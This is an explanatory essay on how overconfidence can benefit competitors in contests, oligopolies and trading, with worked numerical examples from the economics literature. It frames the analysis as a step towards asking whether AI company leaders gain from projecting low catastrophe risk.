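# Overconfidence as an advantage in contests and races, and whether AI leaders are rewarded for projecting low catastrophe risk

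## What overconfidence is and how a false belief could help a competitor

Overconfidence is the belief that one's ability, rank or chances are better than the facts warrant. Researchers have documented it among entrepreneurs, judges, physicians, engineers and chief executives, and have blamed it for wars, strikes, failed businesses and stock-market bubbles. The bias seems likely to harm whoever has it. A person who overestimates her chances enters fights she should avoid and spends money she will not recover, and competitors who judge correctly should overtake her.

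Economists have long relied on an argument made by Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953, that more profitable rivals drive out firms that fail to maximise profit, so the survivors can be treated as if they calculated correctly. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2006), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, start from that argument and construct competitions in which it fails because a moderately optimistic player ends up with more than a realistic one. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, reach a similar result for rivals competing for a resource. Both results depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

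The heads of companies that build advanced AI also compete with one another, for capital, staff and customers, and some of them say publicly how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe. If a false belief can help a competitor, a leader who underestimates that risk might benefit, though it takes several steps to get from the first claim to the second.

### Kinds of overconfidence, and a separate error about risk

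The word covers three different mistakes, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated and named.

- **Overestimation** is rating one's own performance too high. A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, and got three, has overestimated her score.
- **Overplacement** is rating oneself too high against others. A student who thinks hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
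- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and put many such questions, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

These mistakes need not go together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but place themselves below others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but place themselves above others. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they adjust both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, and adjust the guess about others more. Suppose everyone expects to score five on a quiz, but it is very hard and everyone scores two. A typical student might guess three for herself and four for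 the others, which means she overestimates her score and underplaces herself. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Evidence that a founder overrates her product is therefore weak evidence that she overrates it relative to her rivals' products.

Risk optimism means underestimating the chance of harm, which is different from overrating one's own ability. Adam Smith made this distinction in 1776, in a passage that Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) quote at the head of *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*. He separated people's "over-weening conceit" about their abilities from their "absurd presumption in their own good fortune", which leads most of them to undervalue the chance of loss. Johnson and Fowler also list a sense of invulnerability to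 risk separately from inflated views of one's own capability, though they treat both as forms of overconfidence. The distinction matters because an excellent climber can judge her skill correctly and still misjudge the avalanche danger. People can also be too pessimistic about danger. Moore and Healy point to studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as dying in the coming year or being hurt in a terrorist attack.

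### How an error can pay, with numbers

In a contest, rivals try to raise their chances of winning a prize by spending effort they cannot recover. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) gives research races, election campaigns, lawsuits and wars as examples. In the simplest Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning is her effort divided by everyone's total effort. A player who puts in 3 units against a rival's 1 has a 3/4, or 75%, chance of winning. If she wrongly thinks that each unit of her effort counts double, she puts her chance at 6/7, or about 86%. If the prize is worth 10 and each unit of effort costs 1, her perceived payoff (what she expects to earn) is about 5.6, while her true payoff (what she earns on average) is 4.5.

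The error has not helped her so far, but it could once her rival reacts to it. In a simplified variant of a game that Heifetz and colleagues analyse, two business owners, A and B, each decide how many units of capacity to build. Each unit earns 12 minus the total number of units they build, so each owner's expansion hurts the other. An owner's best response is the action she believes will serve her best, given what the other does. Here, it is to build half of what remains after subtracting the other's capacity from 12. If both judge correctly, each builds 4 units and earns 16.

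Now suppose A wrongly believes that her product is better and that each unit will earn 3 more than it really will, so she behaves as if the 12 were a 15. B knows that she believes this.

| Beliefs | A builds | B builds | A expects | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A believes 15, B knows it | 6 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| A believes 18, B knows it | 8 | 2 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
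| A believes 21, B knows it | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| A believes 15, B has no idea | 5.5 | 4 | 30.25 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both believe 15 and know it | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 10 |

With the mild error, A earns 18 instead of 16. If B had stayed at 4 units, A's 6 units would have earned her only 12, so the mistake alone lowers her earnings by 4. B's cut from 4 units to 3 then raises them by 6. Heifetz and colleagues find this pattern more generally. A small bias does almost no direct harm, because it moves the holder only slightly away from her best choice, but it can have a sizeable effect on the rival. A large bias does a great deal of harm. In the table, a belief of 18 puts A back where she started, and a belief of 21 leaves her clearly worse off.

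The false belief works here as a commitment, which binds a player to an action in advance and so changes what rivals choose. Heifetz and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. If a realistic A announced that she would build 6 units, B would have no reason to believe her, because if B did back down to 3, A would do best by cutting her own capacity to 4.5. The overconfident A has no wish to cut back, since she believes 6 is right. If B doesn't know about her belief, however, it still binds her but doesn't change B's choice, and her payoff drops to 13.75.

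The outcome also depends on how B reacts. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, distinguish strategic substitutes, where a rival responds to more aggression by backing off, from strategic complements, where the rival becomes more aggressive too. Capacity in the example is a strategic substitute, and A benefits when B backs off. With strategic complements, if each player's aggression hurts the other, the result of Heifetz and colleagues reverses, and the advantage goes to a player whose bias makes her less aggressive. Optimism helps again if each player responds to more effort with more effort and that effort benefits the other, as it might between partners in a joint venture.

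The example assumes that B knows what A believes and thinks A is wrong, and that A knows this but doesn't change her mind. This may seem odd, but game theorists have a name for it, agreeing to disagree, which means that players know each other's beliefs and each thinks her own are right. Howes and colleagues describe a world of entrepreneurs in which each one thinks she is special, knows that the others think the same of themselves, and considers them all mistaken. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite mixed evidence on whether this is realistic. In a survey, experienced financial managers expected other managers to be overconfident but didn't recognize overconfidence in themselves. In a laboratory experiment, however, most participants thought other people were unbiased. In the capacity game, it doesn't much matter whether B thinks A is mistaken. B has to foresee the 6 units, but would retreat just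 as far if B thought A's product really was better.

### Channels through which the belief can work

The capacity game shows that a false belief can help its holder by changing what rivals do. Much of the economic literature concerns this route. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) reviews theories of why organisations might benefit from overconfident staff. It puts commitment first among three groups of arguments; the other two concern gathering and sharing information, and taking risks.

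A false belief can also help its holder by changing only her own action, but only if something else was already wrong with that action. For example, she may have been too timid or followed a crude rule of thumb. If she was already choosing what was best for her given what others do, she can only lose by choosing differently. Johnson and Fowler's model is an example of this kind of benefit, since no rival in it can detect anyone's bias. Espitia describes a case where the employer gains. An employee who clings to the status quo reacts too little to new evidence, but overprecision makes the same employee treat that evidence as stronger than it is, so the two errors partly cancel.

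Overconfidence can raise or lower effort, depending on what the contestant is wrong about. A contestant who thinks her effort is twice as effective as it is may decide she has nearly won and ease off. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) finds that in two-player contests, a player with middling confidence works harder than the rival, while a player with very low or very high confidence works less hard. A player who thinks effort is less taxing than it is reliably works harder.

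The remaining way overconfidence can help a competitor is by impressing an audience, such as investors, voters, employers or recruits, who hand out money and positions and need not be competing themselves. *Absolute Versus Relative Success* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people deferred to overconfident peers and rated overconfident job applicants as more qualified than those who judged themselves accurately. An audience that rewards confidence has usually mistaken it for competence, whereas in the capacity game B can back down even while thinking A is a fool. Some theorists add that people persuade others best when they have first persuaded themselves. They call this self-deception, which means coming to hold a false belief because it is useful, without knowing that this is why.

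### Winning, earning and everyone gaining

Claims that overconfidence "works" conflate three results. A biased competitor may win more often or finish further ahead of her rivals, she may earn more than she would have with correct beliefs, or everyone may end up better off. The table includes cases where one of these happens without another. When A believes 21, she outbuilds B ten to one and earns ten times as much as B, but 6 less than she would have earned with an accurate belief. With the milder error, she earns more than she would have with an accurate belief, but the two owners' joint earnings fall from 32 to 27, though customers may welcome the extra capacity. If both owners make that error, they earn 10 each, compared with 16 each if both were realists.

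Soldà and colleagues found much the same split in an experiment with 298 students. Pairs earned a joint prize by answering quiz questions, then had to divide it 70 to 30 by arguing over who deserved the larger share. The prize began to shrink after three minutes of argument and was gone thirty seconds later. Before the bargaining, each student privately saw a ball whose colour indicated the better performer with 75% reliability, which let the experimenters raise or lower confidence partly at random.

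When one partner had a good signal and the other a bad one, the confident partner received 44% of the original prize on average and the other 36%. Two partners with bad signals got 39% each. Two with good signals got 27% each, because the prize shrank while they held out. Confidence raised a student's earnings from 39% to 44% against an unconfident partner, but lowered them from 36% to 27% against a confident one. In both cases, it raised her earnings relative to her partner's. The pattern held when the researchers isolated the random part of the signal from real differences in performance. However, the students' confidence came from honest but unreliable feedback rather than self-deception, and the rules made stalemate unusually expensive.

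Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, show that, in theory, moderate overconfidence can put a contestant ahead of an unbiased opponent and can even leave her better off in absolute terms. In a model by Howes and colleagues, entrepreneurs search for good ideas while wrongly believing that their own projects tend to improve with time. This makes them slower to quit after setbacks, so the population as a whole makes better discoveries, and the gap between the most successful and the rest widens. But each entrepreneur bears the cost of her own longer search, and the population is so large that nobody reacts to any one person's bias. Any one of them would therefore do better, on average, by judging her project correctly.

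### From contests to AI leaders: six premises

The argument that competition rewards AI leaders for projecting a low risk of catastrophe needs each of the following premises.

1. **A false belief changes behaviour.** A competitor who thinks too well of her chances acts differently from one who judges them correctly.
2. **Rivals or audiences respond in the holder's favour.** Competitors back off, or investors, recruits and customers offer more than they otherwise would.
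3. **The gain exceeds the cost of the error.** The holder comes out ahead in true payoff after paying for the bad decisions that the belief causes.
4. **What holds for beliefs about ability holds for beliefs about catastrophe.** Underrating a danger brings a competitor the same kind of advantage as overrating her own strength.
5. **Investors reward AI leaders who project low risk.** Leaders who put the chance of catastrophe low raise more money, or raise it on better terms, because they do so.
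6. **Rewarded optimism becomes or stays sincere.** Leaders who profit from stating a low estimate believe it or come to believe it, as opposed to engaging in strategic projection, which is stating a belief for its effect on an audience while privately holding another.

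## Overconfident managers and traders as a commitment to compete hard

In the capacity game, A happened to overrate her product. But owners choose who runs their company, and if a manager's false belief makes rivals retreat, owners have a reason to hire someone who holds it. They can know that the manager is wrong and expect to earn more because of it.

Economists call this strategic delegation, which means handing a decision to someone with different aims because of how rivals will respond. In the early models, owners used pay to change managers' aims. Englmaier (2010), in *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, traces these models to John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman in 1985 and to Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners pay managers partly based on sales revenue so that the managers worry less about costs.

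A false belief can have the same effect as such a contract. Suppose each unit costs 60 to make and sells for 180 minus the total output of two firms. If a manager's pay depends half on profit and half on revenue, she acts as if each unit cost 30. A manager who cares only about profit, but wrongly thinks that units cost 30, chooses the same output. So does one who knows the cost but overestimates what customers will pay by 30 per unit.

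### The formulas, and why both owners can lose

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose their quantities at the same time, and total output determines the price. To keep the arithmetic simple, let costs be zero and the price be 120 minus total output. This is the capacity game at a different scale, except that the owners first choose their managers' beliefs.

Let k₁ and k₂ be the amounts by which the two managers overestimate the 120. Manager 1 chooses her output q₁ to maximise what she thinks is the profit, (120 + k₁ − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. Her best response is q₁ = (120 + k₁ − q₂)/2, and manager 2's has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives:

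- q₁ = 40 + (2k₁ − k₂)/3
- q₂ = 40 + (2k₂ − k₁)/3
- price = 40 − (k₁ + k₂)/3
- firm 1's true profit = (120 − k₁ − k₂)(120 + 2k₁ − k₂)/9

If both managers are realistic, each firm makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If only owner 1 hires a biased manager, firm 1 earns 1,600 + (120k₁ − 2k₁²)/9. This profit peaks when k₁ is 30 and falls back to 1,600 when k₁ is 60. At the peak, manager 1 believes the intercept is 150, and firm 1 makes 60 units and earns 1,800, while firm 2 makes 30 and earns 900. Firm 1 would also choose 60 units if it could commit to its output first (Stackelberg leadership), so hiring this manager gives the owner the full advantage of moving first.

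Owner 2 can hire the same way. Whatever k₂ is, owner 1's best choice is k₁ = 30 − k₂/4, which is above zero unless the rival's manager has a bias of 120 or more. Each owner's choice is the best response to the other's only when both pick 24. Each firm then makes 48 units, the price is 24, and each earns 1,152. The table shows the two firms' profits, with firm 1's first, if each owner chooses between a realist and a manager with a bias of 24.

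| | Owner 2 hires a realist | Owner 2 hires a biased manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 hires a realist** | 1,600 and 1,600 | 1,024 and 1,792 |
| **Owner 1 hires a biased manager** | 1,792 and 1,024 | 1,152 and 1,152 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by hiring a biased manager, whichever kind the rival hires, but both would earn more if neither hired one. Customers benefit because they get 96 units at a price of 24 instead of 80 units at 40.

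*Hiring Biased Managers* (Lee, Wang and Wu, 2025) compares ordinary owners with "Kantian" ones, who each pick the manager they would want every owner to pick. Because Kantian owners consider the joint effect of their choices, they hire relatively conservative managers instead of overconfident ones. In the example here, both would choose a manager who puts the intercept at 90. Each firm would then make 30 units and earn 1,800, half of what a monopolist would earn.

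### Two fund managers and the same piece of news

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, applied the idea to two fund managers trading on private information. Their market is the kind Kyle modelled in 1985. It also contains noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to a share's value, and market makers, who see only the sum of all orders and set the price at the share's expected value given that sum. Heavy buying suggests that somebody has good news, so the market makers raise the price.

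A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how the argument runs:

1. Both managers see the same news. At face value, it implies that a share is worth 240 cents more than the market thinks. News of this kind deserves only half weight, so the correct estimate is 120 cents.
2. Every thousand shares the managers order raises the price by one cent. Their gain per share, in cents, is therefore 120 minus their total order in thousands, which is the Cournot example in another guise.
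3. Two realists order 40,000 shares each. They gain 40 cents a share, or $16,000 each.
4. An overconfident manager gives the news a weight of 62.5% and sees a gap of 150 cents. She orders 60,000 shares. Her rival knows how she trades, expects her to move the price, and orders only 30,000. She earns $18,000 and he earns $9,000.

Her mistake is overprecision, meaning that she trusts her information too much. She isn't especially optimistic about share prices, and she would sell as heavily on bad news as she buys here.

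Market makers also react to the heavier trading. In this simplified version, they make the price less sensitive to orders, because when informed traders order more shares on the same news, each share conveys less of it. The price moves about 8% less per share, which raises the overconfident manager's gain over a realist's earnings from 12.5% to about 22%. *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity*, which extends Kyle and Wang's model to traders who know different things, likewise finds that the market can become more liquid when one group grows more overconfident.

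Kyle and Wang show that an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent and more than she would have earned if she were rational. Whoever hires her cares about the second comparison. For some parameter values, funds choosing their managers face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident ones. With the numbers above and a fixed price response, both funds would pick managers who give the news 60% weight, and each would earn $11,520 instead of $16,000. Whether such traders survive in a market over the long run is a separate question.

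In a later model, trading depends on the traders' overconfidence. *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) models a handful of large traders who disagree about whose information is more precise. Without enough disagreement, they don't trade at all.

### Rivals have to see the bias

If the rival thinks the biased manager is a realist, her bias backfires, as it did in the capacity game. He still makes 40 units, she makes 55, and her owner earns only 1,375.

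Real rivals will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose the rival recognises the manager's bias with probability v and otherwise takes her for a realist, and suppose she can tell which has happened. Her owner's average profit is then

1,600 + v(120k − 2k²)/9 − (1 − v)k²/4

and the best bias is k = 240v/(9 − v). With certain recognition, that is 30. With recognition half the time, it is about 14, and the owner gains 47 instead of 200. With recognition one time in ten, it is under 3 and the gain is less than 2. An owner who hires the full-strength manager, with a bias of 30, needs rivals to recognise her more than about 53% of the time just to break even. So partial visibility leaves room for a bias, but for a much smaller one, and the money at stake shrinks faster than the bias does.

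*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, gives the general result on this condition. In their model, players with all sorts of aims compete, and the more successful types spread. When nobody can observe anyone else's aims, stable outcomes have to be equilibria of the true game, which players who simply maximised their real payoffs could also have reached. In the Cournot example, this means each firm produces 40 units and bias no longer gives a manager an advantage.

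They also found that even rare observation can upset this if the signal fully reveals the opponent's aims. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that the signal's quality matters as well as its frequency. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium of the true game (one where each player would lose by deviating) stays stable, however often players receive it. Occasionally seeing a rival's aims clearly therefore does more to sustain a bias than constantly receiving vague signals about them.

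A bias that nobody can see may still survive if it does its holder no harm. *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence* (Gannon and Zhang, 2020) analyses a game in which two equally able players each decide whether to fight over a resource. For example, the winner might get 6 and the loser 3, with each losing 2 if both fight. A player who thinks she wins more than two thirds of fights will always fight. A realist who recognises this gives way, so she gets 6 and he gets 3. If players can't see each other's confidence, fighting spreads until six players in seven fight, and at that point fighters and yielders both average 3. Most players are then overconfident but earn no more than the realists, so the survival of overconfidence is poor evidence that it gives an advantage.

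It is unclear how well people read each other's confidence in practice. The evidence already described is mixed, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris add a 2016 field experiment in which internet businesspeople recognised that others tend to be overconfident but were unaware of their own overconfidence. In the models, though, it isn't enough to know that rivals are generally overconfident. An owner gains from hiring an overconfident manager only if the rival expects that manager to compete more aggressively than a realist would.

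If a reputation for overconfidence is profitable, realists also have a reason to fake overconfidence. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) studies populations in which some players can deceive others about what they want. In matches without deception, players see each other's aims correctly. Essentially only efficient outcomes, roughly those with the highest joint payoff, can be stable in these populations. The outcome in which two aggressive firms earn 1,152 each is inefficient, because they could have earned 1,800 each.

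### The owner has to leave the manager alone

The commitment holds only to the extent that owner 1 can't overrule her manager. Once the rival has cut output, she would want to cut hers too, like the realistic A in the capacity game. Going from 60 units to 45 would earn her 2,025 instead of 1,800. If she can quietly overrule the manager at that point, she will, and a rival who expects this has no reason to cut back in the first place.

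Pay contracts have this weakness because the two sides can rewrite them in private, while a manager's personality is harder to change. Englmaier makes the related point that owners can still select an overoptimistic manager where regulation forbids a distorted contract or nobody could enforce one.

But evidence can undo a belief in a way it can't undo a contract. Manager 1 expects a price of 60 and a profit of 3,600, but gets a price of 30 and a profit of 1,800. A single season should be enough to make her doubt her belief, and if she corrects it, the advantage disappears. The fund manager can stay wrong for longer, because a share's value depends heavily on luck and a bad trade proves little. This kind of commitment should therefore last longest where results are noisy or slow to arrive.

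Businesses sometimes ignore clear evidence. *CEO Bias and Product Substitutability in Oligopoly Games* (Schroeder, Tremblay and Tremblay, 2022) describes a study that estimated eBay's return on internet advertising at minus 63%. eBay dropped its brand advertising in response, but in follow-up research only 11% of firms changed their spending after learning that such advertising was ineffective. The other firms' inaction could reflect managers' private interests as much as stubborn beliefs, so it is weak evidence that biased managers stay biased.

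Agreeing to disagree matters less than these two conditions. The managers in Englmaier's model think their rival shares their optimism. If manager 1 in the Cournot example made that mistake, she would produce 50 units and expect her rival to do the same. A rival who understood her reasoning would produce 35. Her owner would earn 1,750, a little less than before but still more than 1,600.

### Prices instead of quantities

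Firms often compete by setting prices, which economists call Bertrand competition. Prices are usually strategic complements, meaning a firm tends to answer a rival's price cut with its own. Suppose each firm's sales equal 120 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, with both prices measured as margins over a common unit cost.

| Managers' beliefs | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
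|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 80 | 80 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Manager 1 thinks units cost 15 less than they do | 72 | 78 | 6,264 | 6,084 |
| Manager 1 thinks demand is 15 higher than it is | 88 | 82 | 6,424 | 6,724 |
| Both think demand is 15 higher than it is | 90 | 90 | 6,750 | 6,750 |

In the quantity game, a manager who thinks her costs are 15 lower than they are raises her owner's profit from 1,600 to 1,750. In the price game, the same belief leads her to undercut the rival, the rival cuts its price too, and both firms' profits fall. The classic delegation models found the same reversal, in which owners facing price competition want managers who go easy on the rival.

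When firms compete on price, a manager who overrates demand still helps her owner, but by charging more, which lets the rival charge more too. The rival gets most of the benefit. If both firms hire such managers, both earn more and customers pay higher prices, so the firms no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Choi (2025), in *Biased Managers and Endogenous Delegation*, also finds that overconfident managers restrict output under price competition and tend to make consumers worse off, though in some of the equilibria only one of the two firms delegates.

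Whether overconfidence makes a manager compete hard depends on what the manager is wrong about. Schroeder and colleagues study chief executives who misjudge how closely a rival's product substitutes for their own. In their basic case, owners want a chief executive who underestimates substitutability, whether firms choose prices or quantities. Such an executive overproduces when choosing quantities and overcharges when choosing prices. In the quantity version, if a rival's unit lowers a firm's price half as much as one of the firm's own units does, each owner picks a chief executive who thinks the rival's effect is 20% smaller than it is. Owners can instead prefer someone who overestimates substitutability if the bias also directly changes how the rival responds. Under monopoly or perfect competition, where a firm has no rival it can influence, owners do best with an accurate chief executive.

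Other models differ on how much the mode of competition matters. Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, find that owners hire aggressive managers under both price and quantity competition, and Lee and colleagues get the same result for their ordinary owners. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that the two kinds of competition lead to the same outcome if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives. Owners who choose among a few available personalities presumably have much less control.

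The effect on joint profits follows a clearer pattern. In *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, Berman and Heller (2020) let firms choose how sophisticated their data analysis is. In equilibrium, the firms underestimate how sensitive customers are to price and overestimate the effect of advertising, as real firms seem to. Compared with correct estimates, these errors raise every firm's profits when actions are strategic complements and lower them when actions are strategic substitutes. The error also raises profits in Englmaier's own model of research tournaments, because managers believe they have a head start and ease off, which saves both firms money.

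### How general the result is

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that in almost every game, a player benefits from some distortion of their aims. As in the capacity game, a small bias does almost no direct harm, but they prove that its effect on the player's payoff through other players' responses is almost never zero. In the Cournot example, a manager who overestimates demand by 1 would reduce the owner's profit by 0.25 if the rival kept its output fixed. Once the rival responds, the owner's profit rises by about 13 overall.

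Natural selection, imitation or any other process that spreads types with higher true payoffs will therefore not leave a population made up only of accurate payoff-maximisers. If the population came close to that, a slightly biased player would do better than the rest and her type would spread. The theorem also applies directly to owners, because in almost every game they benefit from hiring a delegate whose aims differ from their own.

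"Almost every" here means that a game drawn at random, in a suitable sense, has no chance of being an exception, just as a dart thrown at a board has no chance of landing exactly on a given line of zero width. The theorem allows any finite number of players and covers altruism, spite and concern for status as well as overconfidence. But it applies only to games in which players choose from a continuous range, payoffs vary smoothly, and the equilibrium lies inside the range rather than at its edge. That excludes games with a short list of options, such as fighting or yielding. It also excludes most endlessly repeated games and games with private information, because these tend to have so many equilibria that nobody can say which one a small bias would lead to.

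The theorem doesn't tell anyone which way the bias should go. It guarantees that some degree of a distortion helps, and for a given game that may be underconfidence or spite. To get overconfidence, one has to look at the particular game. Heifetz and colleagues do this for a family of games in which each player's return per unit of action is 120 (or any other positive number), minus her own action, minus b times the other's action. If players can observe each other's biases, selection leads to an overestimate of

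120b²/(4 + 2b − b²)

As b approaches 1, this approaches 24, the bias that the two Cournot owners chose. At b = 0.5, where the products are more distant substitutes, it is about 6, and at b = 0, where the players don't affect each other, it is zero. At b = −0.5, which corresponds to the price game above, it is about 11. Selection leads to the same values when players see each other's biases with some noise, as long as the noise and the range of initial biases are both bounded.

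The proof also assumes that players reach an equilibrium in which each responds to the others in the way that best serves her own distorted aims. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that this assumption, which is common in such models, artificially restricts the strategies available. A player could, for example, have a policy of refusing to back down from an overconfident rival. In the Cournot example, a rival who held to 40 units whatever manager 1 believed would earn 1,000 against her 55 units, only 100 more than by retreating. The owner of manager 1's firm would then earn 1,375 and have a reason to hire a realist next time.

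## Biased beliefs about ability in contests, tournaments and patent races

In the Cournot example, a manager who overestimated demand by 30 and one who underestimated her costs by 30 produced the same number of units. The kind of error matters much more in a contest, because a player who underestimates the strain of effort works harder, while one who overestimates how much effort helps may ease off.

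Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 in a simple Tullock contest, where effort costs 1 per unit. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first expects to earn 100a/(a + b) − a. An extra unit of effort raises her expected winnings by 100b/(a + b)², so her best choice is to add effort until this equals 1. When both players judge their chances correctly, each spends 25, wins half the time and earns 25 on average.

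### Thinking that effort is cheap

Ludwig and colleagues model an overconfident contestant as someone who underestimates the cost of effort. Suppose she thinks a unit of effort costs 0.5 when it costs 1, and her rival judges the cost correctly and knows about her mistake. She raises her effort, a, until 100b/(a + b)² = 0.5, and he raises his, b, until 100a/(a + b)² = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives b = a/2, so she exerts 44.4 units of effort and he exerts 22.2.

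She now wins two times in three. She expects to earn 44.4 but earns 22.2, less than the 25 she would have earned with correct beliefs. Her rival earns only 11.1. He spends less because he knows about her mistake, and this helps her a little. If he hadn't known and had kept spending 25, she would have spent 45.7 and earned 18.9. If both players make the error, each spends 50 and earns nothing.

Overvaluing the prize has the same effect on effort as underestimating the cost, because a player who believes the prize is twice as large makes the same trade-off as one who believes effort costs half as much. A player also underestimates the cost if she leaves out part of it, such as the chance that the work causes a catastrophe.

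If the absolute advantage that Ludwig and colleagues report only means a better chance of winning, the player in the example already has it. However, a companion paper, *On the Positive Effects of Overconfident Self-Perception in Teams* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011), measures the benefit of a bias by what people earn given their actual ability. By that standard, neither of two equal contestants can gain from a bias. A bias is one way of committing to a level of effort, and *Commitment in symmetric contests* (Possajennikov, 2009) proves that no such commitment can raise a player's payoff in a large class of two-player contests between equals.

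The reason is that two unbiased equals each exert an effort of 25, where a marginal increase in her effort doesn't change her rival's. His best response to her effort a is 10√a − a, which rises until a reaches 25 and then falls. Their contest is therefore a rare exception to the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues that some bias pays in almost every game.

It is no longer an exception once the players are unequal. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who can commit in advance chooses more effort than she otherwise would, and an underdog chooses less. The favourite's effort is already past the level that draws the most effort from her rival, so he backs off if she does more. If an underdog does more, the favourite does more too. In the table, the rival's cost is always 1 and he knows what she believes.

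| Her real cost per unit | She earns if she knows it | She earns if she thinks it is half that | Most profitable belief about her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.4 | 48.0 | As near 0 as possible |
| 0.75 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 0 | 3 |

A contestant earns the most by believing that her cost of effort is twice its real value, minus 1. A clear favourite therefore gains from underestimating her cost, a slight favourite gains almost nothing from doing so, and an underdog gains from overestimating hers. An underdog with a real cost of 2 who believed it was 3 would earn 12.5.

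Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested the commitment logic in the laboratory. Favourites who moved first put in more effort than predicted for a simultaneous contest, and underdogs often chose the best response to that effort. The players also used up significantly more of the prize. But these favourites committed by moving first, so the experiment doesn't show that rivals would react the same way to a favourite's false belief.

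Overconfidence can also be profitable when there are more than two contestants. Dixit found that with many players, any one of them will want to overcommit as long as no rival has a better than even chance of winning, and Possajennikov proves that commitment is profitable in symmetric contests with more than two players. Suppose three equal players compete for a prize of 100. With correct beliefs, each earns 11.1. If one of them thinks that effort costs half what it does, she spends 48 and the others cut back to 16 each. She wins 60% of the time and earns 12, while they earn 4 each. She would do better with a smaller error, earning 12.5 if she thought the cost was two thirds of what it is. But if all three think that effort costs half what it does, they spend 133 in total and lose 11.1 each.

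### Thinking that effort works better than it does

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that political leaders, entrepreneurs and managers typically know the stakes and the effort required, but think too highly of their own prospects. So in their model, a player believes that her effort counts for λ times as much as it does, and they call λ her overconfidence. If her effort is a and her rival's is b, then with λ = 2 she thinks her chance of winning is 2a/(2a + b).

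In a contest for a prize of 100 against a realistic rival, an overconfident player spends 22.8, slightly less than the 25 she would spend with correct beliefs. She expects to win about 65% of the time but wins about 48%.

| λ | She spends | Rival spends | She expects to win | She wins | She earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50% | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 24.95 | 65% | 48% | 24.95 | 27.3 |
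| 5 | 17.2 | 24.3 | 78% | 41% | 24.3 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 85% | 36% | 23.0 | 41.1 |

She spends less because she thinks she is already likely to win. Suppose both players were spending 25. One more unit of her effort would add 1 to her expected winnings, exactly what it costs. But she thinks her chance of winning is already two thirds, so she expects another unit to add only 0.89. She therefore cuts back, even though she knows her rival will outspend her.

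Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Are Overconfident Players More Likely to Win Tournaments and Contests?*, proves that an overconfident player of this kind is always more likely to lose a two-player Tullock contest against an equally able, unbiased opponent. Lien, Zhao and Zheng (2020), in *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*, find the same pattern and show that it extends to underconfidence. Both players' efforts and the biased player's true payoff are highest when she has no bias, although her perceived payoff keeps rising with her confidence. A player who thinks her effort counts for half as much as it does also tries less, in her case because trying seems futile, and spends 20.8.

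The financial damage is small, however, and if both players overrate themselves, both benefit. With λ = 2 for each, they spend 22.2 apiece and earn 27.8 instead of 25. A realistic player facing an overconfident rival would earn 27.3, so she does slightly better by being overconfident too. This is because her lower effort makes the rival feel even safer and ease off further. An organiser who runs the contest to elicit effort loses, since both players try less hard.

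Which model fits better probably depends on the contest. Santos-Pinto says that the model in which players overestimate how productive their effort is suits contests where they know the cost of effort before they enter.

The cost of research is often unknown at the start, so underestimating it is a more natural mistake than underestimating the cost of a lawsuit with quoted fees.

### More than two contestants

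With more rivals, the same belief can make a player work harder. In a contest between five realists, each spends 16 and has a 20% chance of winning. A player who starts to think that her effort counts double puts her chance at 33%, still far from a sure win. She thinks that spending 1 more would add 1.39 to her expected winnings, so she spends more.

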